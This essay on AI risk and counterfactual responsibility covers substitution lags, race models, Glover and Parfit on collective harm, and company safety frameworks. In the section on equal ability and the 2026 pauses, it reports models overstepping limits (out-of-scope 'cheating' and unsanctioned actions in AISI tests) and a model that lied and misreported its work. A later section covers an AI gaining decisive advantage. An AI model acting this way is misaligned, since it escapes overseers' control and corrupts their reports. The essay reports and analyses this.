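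MacAskill returned to persistence in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he answered the common objection that our effects on the distant future will "wash out". People who make this objection often treat extinction as the one exception, and conclude that preventing it matters much more than improving the future survivors will have.

In a summary of the paper *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, MacAskill lists developments that he thinks are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely long-lasting effects. AGI might enforce the rules of an institution, a few people might gain power over the whole world, and civilisation might spread widely through space. The first beings that never die might also appear, and people might design new kinds of beings or learn to alter themselves permanently. For example, an immortal ruler would have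 no successor to change course, and whoever designed a new population could choose its values.

His claim is weaker than a prediction of lock-in, because early events could permanently change the odds of a good future without fixing every detail. He also says he is not very confident that these things will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that trying to influence them is very valuable.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which the paper belongs, includes a section on what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The idea is that a group that can't yet secure power for ever might still keep it, if it can hold on until it develops the means to hold it for longer. If a group's chance of losing power were 10% in the first century and halved every century after that, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, its chance of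 lasting 10,000 years would be about 0.003%. The argument depends on technology continuing to make the group safer, but new technology has often helped rebels and rivals as well.

### How effects fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019) puts the case for fading effects into a mathematical model and asks whether the distant future should dominate our decisions when it is so hard to predict. Someone might push the world into a better state today, but later events, which he calls exogenous nullifying events, could cancel the difference. A negative one ruins the better state, as when people prevent one catastrophe and another destroys humanity later. A positive one produces the better state even if the original effort failed. For instance, if humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation as good as ours.

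In simplified form, the expected value of trying to make a lasting difference is:

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Here p is the change in the probability of reaching the better state, v(t) is how much better that state is in year t, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the difference by year t. If r is 1 in 1,000, this chance is 37% after 1,000 years and about 0.005% after 10,000, so almost all of the effect comes in the first few thousand years.

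If v is constant, the formula reduces to p × v / r. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes Tarsney's comparison of two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme in poorer countries that gives people an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life, and the other is research to prevent an existential catastrophe through a pandemic. Suppose the better state is worth 8 billion healthy years annually, one for each person alive today. If r is 1 in 1,000, that state is worth 8 trillion healthy years in total, so the research is the better choice if it improves the odds of the better state by more than about one in 800 million. If r is 1 in 100,000, the research only has to improve those odds by more than about one in 80 billion.

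Growth makes the answer far more sensitive to r. One of Tarsney's models assumes that civilisation eventually spreads through space at a steady speed, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so dividing r by ten multiplies the result by 10,000, compared with ten in the constant case.

Tarsney finds that the case for giving priority to the far future mostly survives the challenge, but that it may rest on very small chances of astronomical payoffs. A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose we are 99% sure that r is 1 in 1,000 and give a 1% chance to its being 1 in a million. The average duration of an effect is then:

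0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years

About 91% of that comes from the possibility we gave a 1% chance. Someone who thinks it unwise to base important decisions on such remote possibilities can accept all of Tarsney's mathematics and still reject the conclusion.

The same formula applies to an AI's entrenched values. A revolt, a stronger rival or a fatal software error would count as a nullifying event. Finnveden and colleagues in effect claim that AGI could make r extremely small, while people who expect effects to fade think r will stay closer to its value for past empires. Nobody can measure r for an institution that has never existed, so estimates that run to millions of years deserve little confidence. But a bad regime wouldn't have to last that long to be terrible. At r = 1 in 1,000, it would last an average of 1,000 years, or about 40 generations.

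### If machines replaced people

Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without an existential catastrophe in his sense, provided that intelligent machines carried on and flourished. Some prominent researchers would accept this outcome, and a few would welcome it.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, and has argued in interviews since, that AIs will inevitably succeed humans. His reasons are that no world authority can stop the research, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He also thinks succession could be good, and that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. In his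 view, the universe is moving from life that reproduces without understanding itself to intelligence that minds deliberately design. He thinks this growth of intelligence is what has to endure, and that people have played their part if they begin its next stage.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. In *Mind Children* (1988), he describes intelligent machines as descendants that will inherit our culture and knowledge instead of our genes. He also thinks that a person is a pattern rather than a particular body, so a person's mind could in principle move into a machine and go on living. Moravec therefore wants more to endure than Sutton does, because the machines would have to carry on something of human civilisation and perhaps some of the people who made it.

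Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, rejects the idea that people should make way for AI. He wants humans to survive and stay free to decide their own future, and he doesn't see a brilliant machine civilisation as a substitute for them. He often says he works on AI safety because he is concerned for his children and grandson. He also objects to leaving decisions that could affect everyone's survival to the few people who build the technology.

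Kulveit and colleagues likewise count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if AI civilisation thrives. Some readers have asked why a gradual and peaceful loss would be so bad from an impartial point of view, since groups have often declined while others prospered. The answer depends partly on what happens to the people. Nobody would be killed or robbed if people lived full lives and chose to have fewer children, but if AIs took the land and energy people needed to survive, the succession would be mass killing.

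The comparison with children leaves out this difference. Children usually grow up among their parents and inherit from them after the parents die, and parents do not normally have to fear that their children will kill them. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable also does not show that it is good. Even if nobody can prevent it, people can still try to influence which machines succeed them and how those machines treat the people who are left.

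Someone can accept machine successors in principle and still oppose building them now. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes roughly this position. It says that succession need not mean doom, but that avoiding doom seems extremely hard, especially if people lose control by accident. One difficulty is that nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. If the successors were not conscious, Bostrom would class the result as a flawed realisation, however intelligent they were.

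These views also differ on how much one particular AI matters. If it is enough that intelligence continues, many different machines would do, and losing any one of them might change little. But if machines are to inherit human civilisation, as Moravec hopes, only the parts they preserve will endure, so it matters a great deal which machines inherit it.

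## If one AI were not built, would another take its place?

If a company decided not to build an AI, another company might soon build a substitute. How much difference the AI's absence makes depends on three things:

- Delay: how much later the substitute arrives.
- Differences: whether the substitute behaves better or worse, or has stronger or weaker safeguards.
- Effects on other developers: whether rivals race harder or become more cautious.

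Suppose an AI has a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If its developer doesn't build it, a rival will build an equally capable AI three months later, with a 5% chance of causing one. Holding back then raises the risk by two percentage points. But if the first developer's restraint encourages the rival to take more care, and the rival's AI has only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, holding back lowers the risk by one point.

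### How soon would a substitute arrive?

The research institute Epoch AI has measured how long each leading model stays ahead on its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

That figure exaggerates how quickly one company can replace another, because companies often overtake their own models. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. By Epoch AI's scores, no rival matched GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5 came out. A substitute for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, took only 47 days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, a difference too small for the index to measure reliably.

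Substitutes can also come from developers of open-weight models, who publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and run such a model, and the copies can't be recalled. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers private and can switch the model off. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap in capability between open and closed models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has measured that gap in cybersecurity, where the most capable models could do a lot of damage.

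| Comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cybersecurity | 6–7 months in October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cybersecurity | 4–7 months for a model released in June 2026 | AISI |
| Chinese models behind American ones, general ability | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

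The model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the best open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap it measures has narrowed. But Epoch AI's average gap for general ability widened from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

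On these figures, if one leading American company dropped out, a rival might match its next model within two to four months. If every American company dropped out, a Chinese substitute would take closer to seven months, and perhaps longer for some abilities.

However, these lags are for companies following an existing leader. They can hire the leader's staff, train their models on its model's answers and see which ideas work. Without a leader to learn from, they might take longer. The delay could also be shorter. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, notes that companies hold back stronger models for internal research, so a substitute may exist before anyone outside the company knows about it.

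### Equal ability, different conduct

A substitute that scores the same on tests of ability may still behave differently. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models sometimes take out-of-scope actions, which AISI calls cheating. Every model it has checked for this has attempted it. The Decoder reports rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

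Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 score within 0.1 points of each other on Epoch AI's index, but Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, about a third less often than GPT-5.4. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Opus 4.7 would therefore reduce cheating in these tests while leaving the index score almost unchanged.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a different evaluation, from July 2026, in which some models took unsanctioned action outside the test. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 such actions across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

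These rates don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed open internet access, and set-up mistakes made some tasks harder than AISI intended. The runs were also not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

Anthropic's models also had the lowest rates in the cheating tests, but one of them had by far the highest rate in July. Finding out whether a substitute would be safer requires comparing the particular models under conditions like those of actual use.

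Even a company's own next model can be worse in some respects. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, in 29.2% of runs compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and that its own tests show Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be accurate, since the tests were different.

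If the substitute is an open-weight model, its users can remove whatever safeguards it has. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the resulting dispute. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers change their tactics much faster than, say, a hospital can change its defences.

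### When developers held back in 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model would have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

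Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though it restricted access at first, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 ready. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore got an improved Astra between 17 and 47 days later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1.

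The delay was short but may have led to a safer model. OpenAI had also paused training its most capable systems and cut off their internet access before resuming. Bloomberg's report covers the new model's efficiency and skill at professional work, but not whether it stays within its authorised scope any better than GPT-6.1 did.

There had been other pauses in August. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model.

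These cases show that a pause by one or two companies doesn't stop the others from releasing models. They don't show that the others sped up to fill the gap, because new models take months to develop and rivals had probably planned these releases already. We also can't tell whether the pauses made anyone else more careful.

Shelving a model is also different from never building it. Shelving keeps the model away from criminals, but its developer can still lose control of it. OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra, and its staff had tested it. OpenAI says that models as capable as Astra need safeguards during development as well as before release, partly because the model itself might take unauthorised action. AISI similarly warns that capable agents could cause harm while developers use them for internal research.

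### How rivals change the balance of speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses how competition affects the care that developers take. In its mathematical model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to doom but makes AGI arrive later.

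If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

To see why, suppose a simplified contest in which a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's researchers working on speed, and there are 50 such researchers. If two companies have 25 each, one that moves a researcher from safety to speed raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%. If ten companies have five each, the same move raises the chance from 10% to nearly 12%. A company with no rivals gains nothing from the move because it is certain to win anyway.

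Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of companies, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer companies, each can expect to gain from achieving it.

This sounds irrational, but it follows from the fact that losing the race doesn't protect a company from doom. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, doom costs every company 1,000, and the chance of doom is 20% whoever wins. A company that wins can expect:

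0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

If a rival wins, a company can expect a payoff of −200. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give them all zero, but a company that expects its rivals to carry on does better by trying to beat them. So executives can sincerely believe the race is a terrible idea and still take part.

Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments by companies, and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

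In this model, a company can reduce the risk by leaving the race even if rivals take over all its staff and computers, because fewer companies then divide the same resources. Its departure changes how other developers behave, and would do so even if a substitute were certain to arrive. But the result is theoretical. Real investors might respond by funding a new company, which would leave as many competitors as before.

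Competition could also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the timing of deployment and find two dangers. Companies may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, which is more likely when their technologies are similar, or they may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves. In the second case, if one company withdraws, the others lose those lessons and may wait even longer or make mistakes that it would have made first.

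### Risks that replace each other and risks that add up

Companies often build competing AIs alongside each other, but the argument that "someone else will build it" depends on one AI taking another's place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have powerful models in use, and any of these models might cause a disaster.

Suppose there are five systems, each with an independent 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

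1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

Without one of the systems, the chance falls to 7.8%, so each system adds almost its full 2%. Now suppose only one of the five will ever run, and the others are reserves that would replace it. The risk is 2% whichever one runs, so removing any one makes no difference. A developer who says its system hardly changes the risk may be right in the second case but is wrong in the first.

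Real systems are probably somewhere in between, because developers use similar methods and their systems may share flaws. If half of each system's 2% risk came from a flaw common to all five, the total would be about 5.9%, and removing one system would reduce it by about one percentage point. If the whole 2% came from a common flaw, the total would be 2%, and removing one system would not reduce it, because the other four would still have the flaw.

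Deliberate misuse is different because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. The first such model could add a great deal of danger. Once it is available, another like it adds little, and a well-guarded one adds even less. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones therefore matters, because if a closed company withholds a dangerous ability, its restraint may protect the public only until an open-weight model has the same ability. The danger a model adds does not settle how much blame its developer bears.

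### Is superintelligence inevitable?

Some people make a broader claim, that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any company or government does. There is a simple calculation in their favour. Suppose ten developers could build it, and each has a 90% chance of deciding never to. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten abstain is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

If ten developers each independently have a 50% chance of abstaining, the chance that all of them abstain is about 0.1%. Restraint fails if even one developer goes ahead.

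The calculation depends on the developers deciding independently, but a law, a treaty or a frightening accident could influence all of them at once. Many developers say they continue only because others would. If that is true of most of them, the prediction that nobody will stop is partly self-fulfilling, and a credible agreement could change everybody's decision.

History also counts against the idea that people always build whatever they can. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace lists technologies that people have slowed or abandoned for reasons of safety or ethics, including several kinds of genetic research and human cloning. The cases vary in how well restraint worked:

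- In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and then resumed the work.
- Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Many countries have since banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have done it.
- In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them.
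- Most countries have signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than cloning, which offered little money or power, whereas companies and governments expect a great deal of both from AI. Nuclear weapons offered enormous power, but making them requires rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for. The most advanced AI likewise requires huge data centres full of specialised chips. Laboratories that make biological weapons are much easier to hide, and the Soviet Union hid its own.

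AI may become less comparable to nuclear weapons as it becomes cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models' performance within a year. If something similar happened with superintelligence, inspectors would have to watch far more than a few data centres.

None of these cases shows that people could prevent superintelligence for ever. But even if somebody is bound to build it eventually, its date and design may not be fixed. If restraint lasted for decades, as it has with nuclear weapons and cloning, most people now alive might never face the danger, and researchers would have much longer to make the technology safe.

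### When the first superintelligence would have no substitute

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers whether the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. If the project used this advantage to stop its rivals, no second superintelligence would follow.

A lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI improved fast enough. If a rival is always three months behind and AI's abilities double every year, the leader is about 19% more capable. If they double every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if they double every week, about 8,000 times as capable.

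Bostrom therefore pays close attention to how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it took hours or days, two projects would be unlikely to make the transition at the same time, so the first would probably have no competitor. If it took decades, several projects could advance together, and perhaps none would ever dominate. If it took months or years, either outcome would be possible.

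Even a large lead might not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it neither conquered its rivals nor prevented the Soviet Union from building its own. A superintelligence might design better weapons in a day but still need months to build the factories to make them. In that time other governments could attack its data centres or steal a copy of the system.

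If an AI did gain such an advantage, the effect of removing it would depend greatly on when it was removed. If it were never built, a rival might gain the same advantage only weeks later. The rival would then dominate instead, so any difference between the two systems' values could affect the whole future. Once the first AI was in control, it would have no substitute, and no other developer could correct its mistakes.

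The choice of system matters most in this situation, even though another was about to arrive. The situation also gives developers a dangerous reason to hurry. A company that trusts itself more than its rivals may conclude that it has to win, and if several companies think this way, each has a reason to cut back on safety.

### Agreements to stop substitution

A company that slows down on its own may let a less careful one take the lead. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way around this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match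 that commitment.

Outside evaluators could make each company's systems safer, including any that took the place of an AI that was not built, but they would not stop a rival from overtaking a company that had paused. Coordination between companies could prevent that if all the leading developers joined. Global cooperation would be needed to stop developers in other countries from stepping in.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' analysis supports the general idea, since policies that bind companies to a promise can help in their model. In the earlier example, each company would expect −120 from winning the race and zero if nobody built AGI, so all of them would gain from an agreement not to build it, if they could trust it. But each would need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement. Evaluators inside the companies could help by confirming that nobody had secretly carried on.

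Such an agreement would face several obstacles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, and one large company outside the agreement could undermine it. Competition law may also prevent companies from agreeing to develop their products more slowly, unless governments permit it. By November, Bloomberg was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as in a heated battle for business customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to sell shares on the stock market.

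An agreement among American companies alone would also have a time limit if they were unwilling to lose their lead. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, so if Chinese developers kept up their pace, a complete halt by American companies would use up the lead in about seven months. If American companies halved their speed instead, the lead would last about 14 months. To hold back for longer without being overtaken, they would need China to slow down as well.

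## How should a developer's share of the risk be counted when others would build the same thing?

A developer with rivals close behind can defend building a dangerous AI with an old excuse: "If I don't do it, someone else will." People have used it to defend selling arms and working in chemical weapons laboratories. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought that most people would be reluctant to take it seriously, but that it is very hard to answer if we judge decisions by the difference they make.

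Glover does judge them that way, so he accepts the excuse where it is true. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, he holds that an act isn't wrong if it changes nothing. But he thinks many acts only seem to change nothing.

One mistake is what he calls a size illusion. A donation won't end a famine, but it may save somebody's life, and that matters just as much as it would if nobody else were starving. A company would be making the same mistake if it dismissed better safeguards on its model because they would hardly affect the risk from AI. Lowering the chance of human extinction by only 0.001 percentage points would save an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive.

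In Glover's best-known example, 100 villagers each have a lunch of 100 beans. If 100 bandits take one lunch each, each bandit has clearly robbed someone of a meal. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice what any one bandit took, but the village goes just as hungry. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's harm as a hundredth of the whole, or one lunch, rather than as zero.

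This reasoning works when every contribution adds to the harm, but not when there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, where extra votes for a candidate who already has a majority change nothing. AI can do harm in both ways. Each new competitor may add a little to the pressure to hurry, but a second model that helps terrorists may add nothing to the danger from the first.

Glover isn't persuaded by the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how we describe the act. "Releasing a powerful AI" and "releasing an AI that is safer than its rivals" could describe the same decision, but we might dread everyone doing the first and welcome everyone doing the second.

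### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit (1984) argued instead, in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, that an act may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes no difference. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each man can say that the victim would have died anyway, but on Parfit's view each still acted wrongly, because together they killed him.

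Many people still use this argument, but Parfit gave it up. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) says of the mistake he had accused others of making, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He still thought that the two men together had acted wrongly, but he now thought that what each man had reason to believe when he acted could explain what was wrong with that man's conduct.

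If neither man knew about the other, each had every reason to think his shot would kill, so each acted wrongly. If they had agreed to shoot, each had made the other more likely to do so, and the death was not yet overdetermined when they agreed. The hardest case is the one in which they had no agreement but each was certain the other would shoot. Parfit thinks blame may then depend on their motives. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original view but gives intentions a larger role, arguing that they help determine whether the act was permissible.

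AI companies are rarely like the men in that hardest case, because they can't be certain what their rivals will do, and their own plans influence those rivals. Suppose two developers face a 5% risk of catastrophe if both carry on and a 1% risk if both stop. If the risk stays at 5% when only one stops, stopping can't raise the risk and might lower it. Parfit would say that each should stop if there is even a slight chance that the other will too, provided that it loses nothing by stopping.

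But suppose the risk rises to 6% if only one stops, perhaps because that developer can no longer do useful safety research. If p is the chance that the other stops, whatever the first decides, the risks are:

- If the first stops: p × 1% + (1 − p) × 6%
- If the first carries on: p × 6% + (1 − p) × 5%

Stopping is now safer only if p is greater than one in six. Parfit discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Donald Regan, in which two people have both made the second-best choice and either would make things worse by changing course alone. Much of the argument about whether one AI company should pause is about which of these two situations the company is in.

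### Three developers and one disaster

Suppose three developers are each certain to cause the same disaster if they carry on. The disaster is prevented only if all three stop.

The marginal risk of a system is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Here, it is zero for each of the three developers. The total risk, from all systems and hazards together, is 100%. The marginal risks sum to zero, not 100%, so we can't use them to divide responsibility for the disaster.

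The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to make such a division in 1953. We imagine that the participants join one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and take the average over every possible order. Three developers, A, B and C, can join in six orders. Whoever joins first adds the whole disaster, and the other two add nothing. Each developer comes first in two of the six orders, so its share, known as its Shapley value, is:

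(2 × 100% + 4 × 0%) / 6 = 33⅓%

The shares always add up to the total, and they can be unequal. Suppose A's system alone would create a 6% risk, while B's and C's would each create 3%. Suppose also that their dangers overlap completely, so the total is just the risk from the worst system running:

| Developer | Risk if it were the only one | Marginal risk | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 3 points | 4 points |
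| B | 3% | 0 points | 1 point |
| C | 3% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Total | 6% with all three | 3 points | 6 points |

The marginal figures add up to half of the risk, while the Shapley values add up to all of it. A has the largest Shapley value because its system is the most dangerous.

These shares could be useful to a court or an insurer. If the three equally dangerous developers caused $900 billion of damage, each would owe $300 billion. If each instead had to pay only for its marginal effect, none would owe anything and the victims would not be compensated.

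But a developer's Shapley value doesn't measure how much the risk would fall if that developer withdrew. If one of the three equal developers stops, the risk stays at 100%, and each remaining developer's share rises from a third to a half.

Parfit illustrates why people should choose by the difference their choice makes rather than by their share of a total. Four people are needed to rescue 100 trapped miners, and five are available, including you. You could join the rescue or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you count a quarter of the miners as yours, joining seems to save 25 lives and looks better than saving ten. But if you go elsewhere, the fifth person takes your place, and all 110 people live.

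A developer's share also depends on whom we count as a participant. Suppose all three equal developers need chips from one supplier. If we include the supplier, its Shapley value is 75%, because it adds the whole disaster unless it joins first, and each developer's value falls from about 33% to about 8%. The supplier does have more power to prevent the disaster than any one developer, but it would be strange to conclude that it deserves nine times as much blame, especially if it didn't know what the developers were doing. A company's share is therefore at most a starting point for judging its responsibility.

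### What the companies' own rules count

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without more protection. The same problem arises in these frameworks, because a company can always compare its model with what others have built.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* came close to counting only marginal risk. It based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic plans it listed. Read literally, this test would let all three developers in the example continue, because none of their systems would be the only one able to cause the disaster.

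Meta replaced that document in April 2026, as *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The main test in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to such a plan. Several models can do that at once, so a company can no longer pass simply by pointing to a rival. If deploying a model could contribute in this way, Meta promises to deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The old phrase now appears only in the highest of the framework's three risk levels, as one of two ways a model can reach that level.

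OpenAI's standing rule is about the risk from its own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company won't deploy a model with "High" capability, the lower of its two danger levels, until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. But when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added an exception. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company says it would first:

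- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
- say publicly that it is making an adjustment
- check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm

OpenAI also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than the common summary that OpenAI will lower its standards if a rival does. But exceeding a careless rival's safeguards may require little. If the rival's safeguards stopped 80% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet this condition by stopping 81%, even if it had previously stopped 99%. The main limit on added risk would then be the third condition, which measures the effect against a world the rival has already made more dangerous.

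The exception may not last in this form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements, is meant to work alongside the one being rewritten.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

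Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, gives the reason for the change. It argues that, from society's point of view, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The earlier example, in which stopping alone raises the risk from 5% to 6%, describes the same situation.

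The policy now promises delays in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which means, roughly, models that could replace the company's entire research staff or have dramatically sped up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
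- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These promises leave out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. It did pause some of its riskier training that summer.

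*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends the change. It points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The writer also accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if others didn't, and that the company is responsible for that impression. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post replies that the old policy was clearly written as unconditional. If Anthropic had meant its promises to depend on what others did, it could have written that. I think the commenter is right about how the old text read, though this doesn't show that an unconditional promise was a good idea.

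The three companies therefore take their rivals into account at different points. OpenAI's exception applies after a rival has released a dangerous system, and outsiders can often check whether that has happened. Anthropic's promises depend partly on what competitors will soon develop, which is much harder to know. Meta's main test doesn't depend on its rivals, although the company compares each model with similar ones when assessing risks.

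### Why anyone would count only the added risk

The case for counting marginal risk is that a decision can't change what other people have already done. If anyone can download three equally dangerous models, banning an identical fourth would deprive its users of the benefits and protect almost nobody.

This argument is especially common in the debate on open-weight models. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that researchers should compare the risks of these models with those of existing technology, such as closed models and internet search. They found that much of the research on misuse did not make this comparison well enough to show how much risk open models added. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also focused on this marginal risk in a report that year, and recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not yet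 restrict them.

Suppose that 15% of amateurs with an open-weight model can write a workable plan for making some poison, and 12% of similar people can do it with a search engine alone. The model then adds three percentage points. A study without the search-engine group would make the model's effect look five times as large as it is.

The comparison has to be with what criminals can get, though. If a closed model's safeguards work, an open-weight model that scores the same on every test of ability could still add a great deal of risk, because criminals can remove its safeguards. Its developer can't discount that risk on the grounds that an equally capable closed model is already available.

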